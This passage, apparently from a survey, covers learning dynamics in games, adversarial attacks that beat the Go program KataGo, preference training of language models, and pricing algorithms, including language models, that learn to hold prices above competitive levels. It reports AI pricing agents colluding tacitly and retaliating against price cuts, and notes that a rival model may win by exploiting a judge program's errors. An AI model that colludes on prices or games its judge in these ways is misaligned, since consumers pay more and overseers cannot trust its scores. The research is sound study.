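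Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, derived the expected number of cycles for five types of random game. In a symmetric game, exchanging the players' actions exchanges their payoffs. In an antisymmetric game, it also reverses the sign of both payoffs. In a common-interest game, both players always receive the same payoff. For 100 actions per player, their formulas give these averages:

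| Type of game | Equilibria in fixed choices | Best-reply cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | 1 | 1.7 |
| Symmetric | 1.99 | 2.1 |
| Antisymmetric | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| Zero-sum | Almost 0 | 1.8 |
| Common-interest | 50 | 0 |

Zero-sum games have only slightly more cycles than games with independent payoffs. The main difference is that zero-sum games with many actions almost never have an equilibrium in fixed choices, and without one, players who follow best replies never settle. The chance of having one falls from 2/3 with two actions per player to about 1 in 9,200 with ten.

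Even large games have few cycles, except for common-interest games, because the expected number grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of actions per player. The longest cycle typically involves on the order of √n actions per player, so on the order of 100 when each player has 10,000. Karelas and colleagues leave open how many moves players take to reach a cycle or an equilibrium, and what happens when payoffs are only partly correlated.

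### The order of moves

The failure rate also depends on how players take turns. Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that the order of moves has almost no effect on convergence in potential games but matters across random games as a whole. Players who move in a fixed order rarely reach a pure-strategy equilibrium in large games, even when one exists. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, prove that the share of games in which successive best replies converge falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

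A random order can reverse this result. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) proves that in almost every game with many players and an equilibrium in fixed choices, some sequence of best replies leads to that equilibrium from any other combination of actions. Players who move in a random order will eventually follow such a sequence. About 63% of large random games with independent payoffs have such an equilibrium, so changing from a fixed to a random order can raise the success rate in many-player games from almost zero to about this share.

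Karelas and colleagues cite a proof about random games with independent payoffs. If such a game has an equilibrium in fixed choices, players who accept any improvement usually reach one, while players who accept only the best reply usually do not.

### Random games and real ones

These frequencies describe the populations of games that the researchers sampled. Galla and Farmer suggest that one can predict how learning will behave in a particular game from its payoff correlation and the players' memory, because any payoff table could have come from the random population. But a particular table may still be very unusual in that population.

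Suppose each firm in the earlier two-firm quantity game can produce any whole number of units from 0 to 6. The correlation between the firms' profits across the 49 cells of the payoff table is −0.56, and it approaches −0.64 with a finer choice of quantities. In a random game, such opposed payoffs and a large number of actions would make a cycle very likely. But the quantity game has no best-reply cycles, because it has an exact potential however many quantities the firms can choose from.

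The payoffs in this game follow a simple rule, so neighbouring quantities give similar profits, whereas the payoffs in neighbouring cells of a randomly drawn table are unrelated. Prices, bids and control settings also have a natural order, and their payoffs often change gradually, so random tables model them poorly.

Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games are not random and compare their method with Robert May's work in ecology, which showed that large, randomly generated ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists began to ask what makes them different. A random sample of games provides a similar baseline. If learning converges more often in real games than in random ones, researchers can look for the structure responsible, such as a potential function. The 2019 version of their paper limits the question to systems that nobody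 has designed to encourage convergence.

An engineer with one particular game can examine it directly. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a game's sink equilibria, which are sets of cells that players cannot leave if they move one at a time and never accept a lower payoff. In the three-by-three table above, (C, C) is the only sink equilibrium, because the column player can leave the cycle by choosing a move that gives 5 instead of one that gives 6. The method takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, but the table for ten players with ten actions each has 10 billion cells.

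## Experiments with agents trained by self-play

Researchers first encountered cycling as a practical problem when they trained generative adversarial networks. Both the generator and the discriminator usually take gradient steps, and engineers found this training hard to stabilise. Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024), in *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit those difficulties with inspiring much of the recent work on learning rules for games. However, unstable training does not prove that the networks cycle, and Hsieh and colleagues left open whether large networks do.

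Sidahmed and Chavdarova argue that rotation also helps explain why results in multi-agent reinforcement learning vary so much between random seeds. One of their remedies, lookahead, runs an ordinary optimiser for k steps and then moves the players part of the way back to where they started. In the game xy with η = 0.1, 20 plain steps carry the players about a third of the way round the origin and 10% farther out. Moving them halfway back to their starting point in a straight line then leaves them 43% closer to the origin than when they started. In tests on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, methods of this kind came closer to the equilibrium than standard optimisers did.

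Rewards are a poor measure of how well such agents play, because two equally bad players in a zero-sum game each average zero. Experiments therefore separately report win rates against particular opponents, exploitability by a worst-case opponent, and whether the strategies stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows Rock has converged and beats anyone who always shows Scissors, but loses every game to an opponent who always shows Paper.

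### Policy gradients in five games with hidden information

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself. Many researchers expected single-agent algorithms to fail at this in games with hidden information, where good players usually have to randomise, so they adapted methods with equilibrium guarantees. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was necessary.

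The five games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on three-by-three boards where players cannot see each other's moves. In the two "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can tell apart. Most earlier studies reported exact exploitability only for much smaller games, such as Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 information states.

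A new program could find the best possible opponent for any policy in about 30 to 90 seconds. A policy's exploitability is that opponent's average score per game when it plays each side half the time, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If there are no draws, a policy with an exploitability of 0.2 loses 60% of its games to this opponent.

They compared seven algorithms:

- NFSP, based on fictitious play, trains a network to best-respond to the average of past policies.
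- PSRO, based on double oracle, finds an equilibrium among the policies trained so far, trains a best response to it and adds that response to the pool.
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), keeps regret low at each information state separately, so that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium.
- R-NaD is the regularised Nash dynamics described earlier, which pulls policies towards a reference and periodically replaces it.
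- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) are generic policy gradients.

The researchers tried 50 random settings of each algorithm (350 in all) on every game, using three random seeds for each. They then reran the best five settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not bias the comparison. The two stages totalled 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

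The three policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO succeeded only in some runs of Dark Hex, and ESCHER was never competitive. In head-to-head play, PPO earned between 0.09 and 0.28 per game against NFSP, depending on the game, and between 0.28 and 0.49 against PSRO.

Exact calculations for the four board games show how much better a policy can be. The first two columns give the exploitability, after 512 iterations, of methods that store a strategy for every information state and use no neural network. The last column gives the exploitability level that the best tenth of PSRO's settings reached.

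| Game | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play | PSRO with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.72 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

After 10 million steps, MMD had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. These values were far lower than PSRO's but more than 100 times higher than discounted CFR's. The policy gradients therefore performed best only among methods that train networks on sampled play. Dark Hex is an unusually easy test of equilibrium learning, because the first player can force a win without randomising.

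PSRO's results got worse in all four board games when the researchers allowed up to 20 times as many practice games to train each best response, probably because fewer responses then fitted into the same 10 million steps.

### Entropy bonuses and limited step sizes

Rudolph and colleagues expected PPO to work because MMD already did and the two algorithms have similar updates. MMD's update raises the expected payoff, pulls the policy towards a reference policy and penalises large changes. PPO's update also raises the expected payoff, usually with an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random, and it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update.

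Matching pennies shows why the size of the bonus matters. Suppose each player's payoff includes τ times the entropy of its own strategy. At the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are then 4τ ± 4i, so gradient play on the probabilities converges locally if

η < τ/(2(1 + τ²))

With τ = 0.01, learning is as slow as in the earlier game with eigenvalues 0.01 ± i, where halving the distance from the equilibrium took about 14,000 steps at best. With τ = 0.1, halving the distance takes about 140 steps.

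Popular software libraries set PPO's entropy coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default, but in the experiments, values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. Researchers who saw PPO fail with ordinary single-agent settings may therefore have been using too small a coefficient.

These results limit where the non-convergence theorems matter in practice, but do not contradict them. The theorems on LQ games and uncoupled rules concern general-sum games, whereas these five games are two-player and zero-sum. The circling in matching pennies occurs when there is no bonus. Theory also supports the regularised version. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, prove convergence for games with hidden information.

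The experiments also did not test whether learning converges. They measured exploitability, which preliminary runs suggested would keep falling after 10 million steps. By default, their version of PPO lowered its learning rate during each run. This makes the policy change more slowly whether or not it is near a resting point, as shrinking steps do in the game xy.

The tuning may also be hard to copy, because the researchers chose settings by exact exploitability, which nobody can compute for a game like full-scale poker. They call their conclusion a hypothesis because four of the five games are similar and they tested only one algorithm from each rival family.

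### Improving on the generic methods

Later work explains part of R-NaD's poor results. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept R-NaD's changing reference but replaced its update rule, a neural version of the replicator dynamic, with PPO. In the larger games, this removed much of the gap between R-NaD and their own method, NashPG, which also combines PPO-style updates with a changing reference. In the small games of Kuhn and Leduc poker, it could make R-NaD worse. R-NaD's problem in the larger games was therefore mainly its update rule rather than the regularisation.

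Both too little and too much regularisation also increased exploitability. With too little, noise in the updates dominated. With too much, MMD settled far from the equilibrium because its reference never moved, while NashPG and R-NaD improved too slowly. NashPG did not diverge in any reported game, but its practical version has no convergence proof. In head-to-head play, it beat MMD at two-player Texas Hold'em, but the difference at liar's dice and Battleship was too small to be reliable.

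A second improvement is to the signal PPO learns from. To judge an action, PPO adds up the prediction errors that follow it, including those caused by later random choices. In a single-agent task, the agent becomes less random as it learns, so this noise fades. In a game with hidden information, the noise persists because the equilibrium strategies are random. In matching pennies, for example, both sides of the coin are worth 0 to the matcher at equilibrium, but a single game makes the chosen side look worth 1 or −1.

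In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) remove much of this noise by averaging over the actions that players might have taken later. They first tuned PPO and similar methods until they beat the results of Rudolph and colleagues on three games. Their new method reduced exploitability by more than a further 15%, using about 5% more computation.

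For larger games, they report only results against particular opponents. In two-player Texas Hold'em, their program beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand over a million hands, with a reported uncertainty of 0.019. It also beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game. Neither result gives an upper bound on how much a specialised opponent could win against the program.

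### Exploiting a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, so an optimal player never needs to randomise. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that beat it almost every time. KataGo does not learn during a match, so the attacker has an ordinary single-agent task without the moving-target problem.

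The researchers trained an attacker with a method like KataGo's own, except that the attacker played against KataGo rather than itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 99% of games when KataGo did no search, more than 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. If the attacker plays both colours equally often, a 97% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 on the scale used above.

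The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts have used the same trick to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo probably gets too little practice against such attacks because it trains against copies of itself, which seldom play in a way that leads to them. A player could fix this failure without randomising, unlike the cycling in matching pennies.

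Defences have blocked particular attacks without making KataGo safe. An earlier attacker, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget, won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too soon. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then repeated the training against the defended program and obtained the ring attack, which won all 1,048 test games when the program played without search. The weakness also remained in versions of KataGo that had practised against the ring attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested further defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

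Attacks of this kind are also the main way to estimate exploitability in games too large for exact calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a PPO attacker eventually won more than half of its games against the policies from every method tested. It won about 99% of its games against a policy that PPO had first learned in a single-player setting.

Such estimates are only lower bounds, because a better attacker might win more. *NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten attackers against each policy. In one test, against two of the ten trained pairs of policies, the attackers scored lower on average than the policies did against each other, so the attackers had not trained for long enough. The same experiments suggest that policies trained with regularised learning are still far from unexploitable in large games. Across three checkpoints, MMD's estimated exploitability fell from 0.79 to 0.68 in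 one game and from 1.20 to 0.83 in another.

### When plain self-play cycles and when it improves

In a small comparison that isolates the effect of regularisation, the independent researcher Savcı (2026, *GARIP*) ran several learning rules for 5,000 steps on games with a payoff table and measured the exploitability of the final strategies. Exploitability here is the two players' combined gap, which is at most 2 in rock-paper-scissors.

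| Learning rule | Rock-paper-scissors | Random game with ten actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1.999 | 2.522 |
| Optimistic mirror descent | 0.0004 | 0.063 |
| MMD, fixed reference | 0.0000 | 0.121 |
| R-NaD, periodically replaced reference | 0.0012 | 0.094 |
| GARIP, running-average reference | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Plain self-play ended almost as exploitable as possible in rock-paper-scissors. MMD's perfect score there is partly luck, because its uniform reference strategy is already the equilibrium. In the random game the equilibrium is not uniform, so MMD stops short of it. GARIP avoids this bias by combining an optimistic step with a pull towards the running average of the player's own past strategies. These runs used default settings. With careful tuning, R-NaD did about as well as GARIP.

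Savcı then trained networks on board games and measured how often a newly trained attacker beat each final policy:

| Game | Plain self-play | MMD | R-NaD | GARIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi (a small relative of chess) | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |

In Animal Shogi, plain self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, and it beat GARIP in 59% of their direct games. The attacker's win rate against self-play fell steadily during training, from 52% to 28% in the diagnostic run. Savcı concludes that self-play does not cycle in this game, so regularisation only weakens the player. In Connect Four the attacker's win rate hardly fell, which he takes as a sign of cycling. This is weaker evidence than the rock-paper-scissors result, because slow learning would have the same effect. The attackers were also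 trained only briefly, so a policy that keeps their win rate below 50% may still be far from an equilibrium.

### Language models trained on preferences

Developers commonly train language models on judgements about which of two answers is better. The standard method fits a score to each answer and trains the model to produce answers with high scores. This assumes that if judges prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A group of judges can violate this assumption even if each of them is consistent. Suppose equal numbers of judges hold these three rankings:

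| Judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A | B | C |
| Second group | B | C | A |
| Third group | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this pattern. If the training data cover the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model has no basis for choosing among them.

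An alternative is to treat the comparison as a zero-sum game. Two models answer the same question, and the one whose answer the judge prefers wins. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training a model towards the equilibrium of this game, which they called Nash learning from human feedback. With the judges above, the game is like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger answer wins only two-thirds of the time. A model that always gives A loses two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C, but a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival.

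Plain self-play can cycle here as well. If a model always answers A, a new version can beat it by answering C, the next can beat that by answering B, and the third can win by returning to A. Judges prefer each version to the last by two to one, so a developer who tracks only the win rate against the previous version would think the model was steadily improving, even though it is back where it started after three rounds.

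Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which stays fixed. Suppose the original model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the penalty has weight τ = 0.1. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the model answers A about 45% of the time, B 13% and C 42%. A rival that always answers C wins 55% of comparisons against this model, down from 62% against the original. The penalty can stop the cycling, but it leaves the model somewhat exploitable.

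A developer could remove this remaining bias by replacing the reference from time to time, as R-NaD does, though experiments on ordinary games suggest that the timing matters. In a simple two-player grid game, Savcı found that R-NaD never ended with an easily exploited policy when it replaced its reference every 100 updates. It ended with one in 25% of runs when the interval was 200 updates and in 55% when it was 800, because an outdated reference pulls the policy back towards old behaviour. The safe interval for a language model could be quite different.

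Rudolph and colleagues list language-model alignment among the applications where policy gradients might replace more complicated game-theoretic methods. Their evidence comes from games whose exploitability can be computed exactly, but a developer cannot compute it across every answer a language model might give. The developer can instead train a rival model to produce answers that a judge prefers, and measure how often it wins. If the judge is a program, the rival may win with answers that the program wrongly prefers, much as the attacker trained against KataGo wins without playing good Go.

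## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

In board games and poker, a learner fails if an opponent can beat it. Two firms' pricing programs can do well by that standard and still harm customers, because programs that learn against each other may settle on high prices that earn both firms more than competition would. Researchers have reproduced this many times in simulations, but they disagree about why it happens and how common it is in real markets.

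### Two Q-learners in one market

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run return from each action in each state (a Q-value) and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. After each action, it moves that action's Q-value a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

For a Markov decision process, Q-learning provably finds the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state while exploring less and less. The proof assumes fixed rewards and transition probabilities, but a rival that is also learning changes both. Two Q-learners may still converge, but researchers have to run them to find out.

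Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did so for two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. In each period, both firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, knowing only the two prices from the previous period. Each program therefore has 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

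Two outcomes serve as benchmarks:

| | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single period | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly (highest joint profit) | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 |

In the single-period game, firms that use gradient play and start near the equilibrium converge to the competitive price, much like the quantity-setting firms discussed earlier. They converge because the Jacobian at the equilibrium, about [[1.89, −0.79], [−0.79, 1.89]], has positive eigenvalues (2.68 and 1.09).

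A firm that remembers its rival's last price can punish a price cut. If both firms are charging the monopoly price, the best undercut, to about 1.66, earns 0.412 for one period. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, the undercutter earns 0.223 in each later period, so undercutting is profitable only if γ is below about 0.39. At γ = 0.95, the monopoly price can therefore be part of an equilibrium of the repeated game.

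Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

(average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The simulations covered 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 runs of each. Nearly all runs converged, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination studied most closely, the gain was 85%, which corresponds to both firms charging about 1.77, or 20% more than the competitive price. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

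This outcome is a success for the firms. The demand formula implies that, at a price of 1.77, they together gain about 0.20 per period compared with the competitive price, while their customers lose about 0.27.

### A forced price cut

To find out how the programs kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

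They interpret this as punishment that the programs learned by trial and error. In support, they found that programs without memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point.

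### Learning time and the choice of algorithm

With learning and exploration rates in the middle of the range, convergence took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years for a firm that changes its price every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

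Calvano and colleagues had already discussed this problem in 2020, pointing out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle and that firms could train their programs in a simulator first. But such training carries over poorly to a new rival. When they paired programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but at five minutes per period, that recovery would still take months of trading at real prices.

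The result also depends on how much the programs explore. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a finding that Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough, and notes little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. But competing firms might not choose to explore that much. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) lets two firms each choose an exploration rate before their Q-learners play. He proves that in every equilibrium of this choice, both firms earn more than at the strict equilibrium of the single-period game. In his simulations, the firms tend to explore more than would be best for their joint profit.

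Other learning rules can lead to competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) cites a proof that the average price over time converges to the competitive price if both sellers have low swap regret, the property that also protects a learner from exploitation. A regulator could in principle require such algorithms, but firms have little reason to adopt them voluntarily because they profit from high prices.

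The order of moves and the number of available prices also affect the outcome. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated Q-learners that take turns setting prices. They converged to collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended in cycles in which prices were still above the competitive level.

### Learned punishment or incomplete learning

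Part of the dispute is over the definition of collusion. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, whereas *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the term for any price above the competitive level. The remaining disagreement is over whether the simulated programs have learned a reward-and-punishment scheme.

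Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. They reproduced both the high prices and the response to a forced cut. When they instead forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, on average to about 1.51, although the first firm had done nothing to warrant retaliation.

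They attribute this to the programs' fixed policies, which together determine the next pair of prices from the current one. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 possible price pairs led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar property in 92% of their runs, but took it to mean that the programs resume cooperation after a punishment.

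A firm could in theory punish every departure from the usual prices, including increases, so the stronger objection is that the supposed punishment leaves some deviations profitable. Calvano and colleagues had found that both programs played best responses in about half of the runs, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that both programs played best responses in only one of their 1,024 pairs.

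They attribute the difference mainly to which deviations were tested. As they read the earlier test, it changed a single price in a state that occurs in normal play and assumed that the firm then returned to its learned policy. In their own replication, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but a firm that planned all its later prices around the rival's fixed policy could raise its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The programs had also trained for a fixed 2 million periods, whether or not their policies had become stable. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study, the average gain was still 10.4%.

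The punishment therefore deters a simple price cut but not a well-planned one. Prices stay high because the programs have stopped exploring and never find the better plan. This is a failure to optimise, even though both firms earn more than they would under competition. A firm with a better planner would have a reason to depart from the high prices.

In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the trained programs with a rival that charged a high price until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it. The researchers take this as evidence that the programs have no working model of their opponent, but this test is less convincing because the programs had never met such a rival and could no longer learn.

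Firms can also reach high prices without threats, through a statistical error. Suppose firm 1 sells 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, firm 2 sells 10 − 2p₂ + p₁, and neither has any costs. The competitive price is 3.33. If each firm estimates its demand from past sales but ignores its rival's price, and the two prices happen to rise and fall together, each sees its sales drop by 1 unit, not 2, when it raises its price by 1. It concludes that its demand is 10 − p and charges 5, which is the monopoly price.

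*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which pricing systems that estimate demand and then optimise settle on prices above the competitive level. The results do not require the firms' algorithms to be exactly synchronised. These systems are much simpler than Q-learning, so learning programs could raise prices even if firms do not use Q-learning.

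### German petrol stations

Researchers can inspect and disturb the programs in a simulation, but they cannot learn from it what real firms' software does. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers real firms, but the researchers could not inspect or disturb the software. The study examines German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

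The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in crude oil prices and local weather, according to a summary by two of them (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

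Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) by about 15%.

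That increase could simply come from better forecasts of demand. The comparison between local markets is therefore more informative. The 2021 working paper by Assad and colleagues used three measures of behaviour, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and reported these changes in margins:

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
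| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

A 2020 draft by Assad put the last figure at 28%, and Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets where all two or three stations adopt. The estimate has changed between versions, but the published paper still finds that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts. Better forecasting would not explain this, because it should also help a station with no competitors, or one whose competitor has no software.

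The evidence that the programs learned to avoid competing is less direct. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which the working paper takes as a sign of slow learning. Yet a year contains about 105,000 five-minute periods, an eighth of the number the simulated Q-learners needed on average. If the software learned to keep prices high, it either learned faster than the Q-learners or did not start from scratch.

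After both stations adopted the software, each was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This looks more like targeted punishment than the simulated programs' behaviour does, because those programs cut their prices after a rival's cut or rise. However, the researchers used fast reactions as one sign of adoption, so their method may have produced part of this result. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same supplier's software, which might coordinate their prices without either program learning about the other.

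Evidence from other markets is similar but less specific. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites studies that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, and higher prices for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence of collusion when people could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Prices fell in later rounds because participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices.

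*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that coordination between algorithms that set both prices and advertising bids can benefit consumers as well as sellers.

### Language models that set prices

Language models need no long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language model set each firm's price in a version of the same simulated market, with instructions to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the models were not given the demand formula or told that their rival was a program. They could communicate only through their prices. In runs of 300 periods, they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

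Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. Instructions that repeated the focus on long-term profit led to profits close to the monopoly level, while those that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

The models write out their reasoning, so Fish and colleagues could directly test one cause of the high prices. They returned a run to an earlier point, replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about avoiding price wars is thus one reason the models keep prices high, and they produce it without having learned from this rival.

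The high prices persisted with GPT-5.2, a newer model. They also persisted when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent. This matters because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms' models, instructions and information differ.

### What the law can reach

In the United States, collusion is illegal only if there is an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices set by programs that never communicate are therefore generally lawful, and that the algorithmic pricing cases brought so far have alleged some form of agreement. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and programmed their software to set those prices.

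Recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing tool. In June 2026, consumers filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol station operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP had used an AI tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). The US Justice Department has a long-running case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a federal court let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. Because these cases involve shared software and data, they provide little evidence about programs that learn separately.

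Separate learners would require a different approach. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' algorithms and test them in a simulated market, and Clark and Ershov would flag any that retaliate against price cuts. But *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can, with positive probability, settle permanently on high prices in a way that tests for punishment may miss. Such a test would also clear the two firms that misread their demand and charge 5. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead consider disrupting the pairs, for example by retraining the programs or introducing a new competitor. That would lower prices at first, but programs that are still learning could raise them again.
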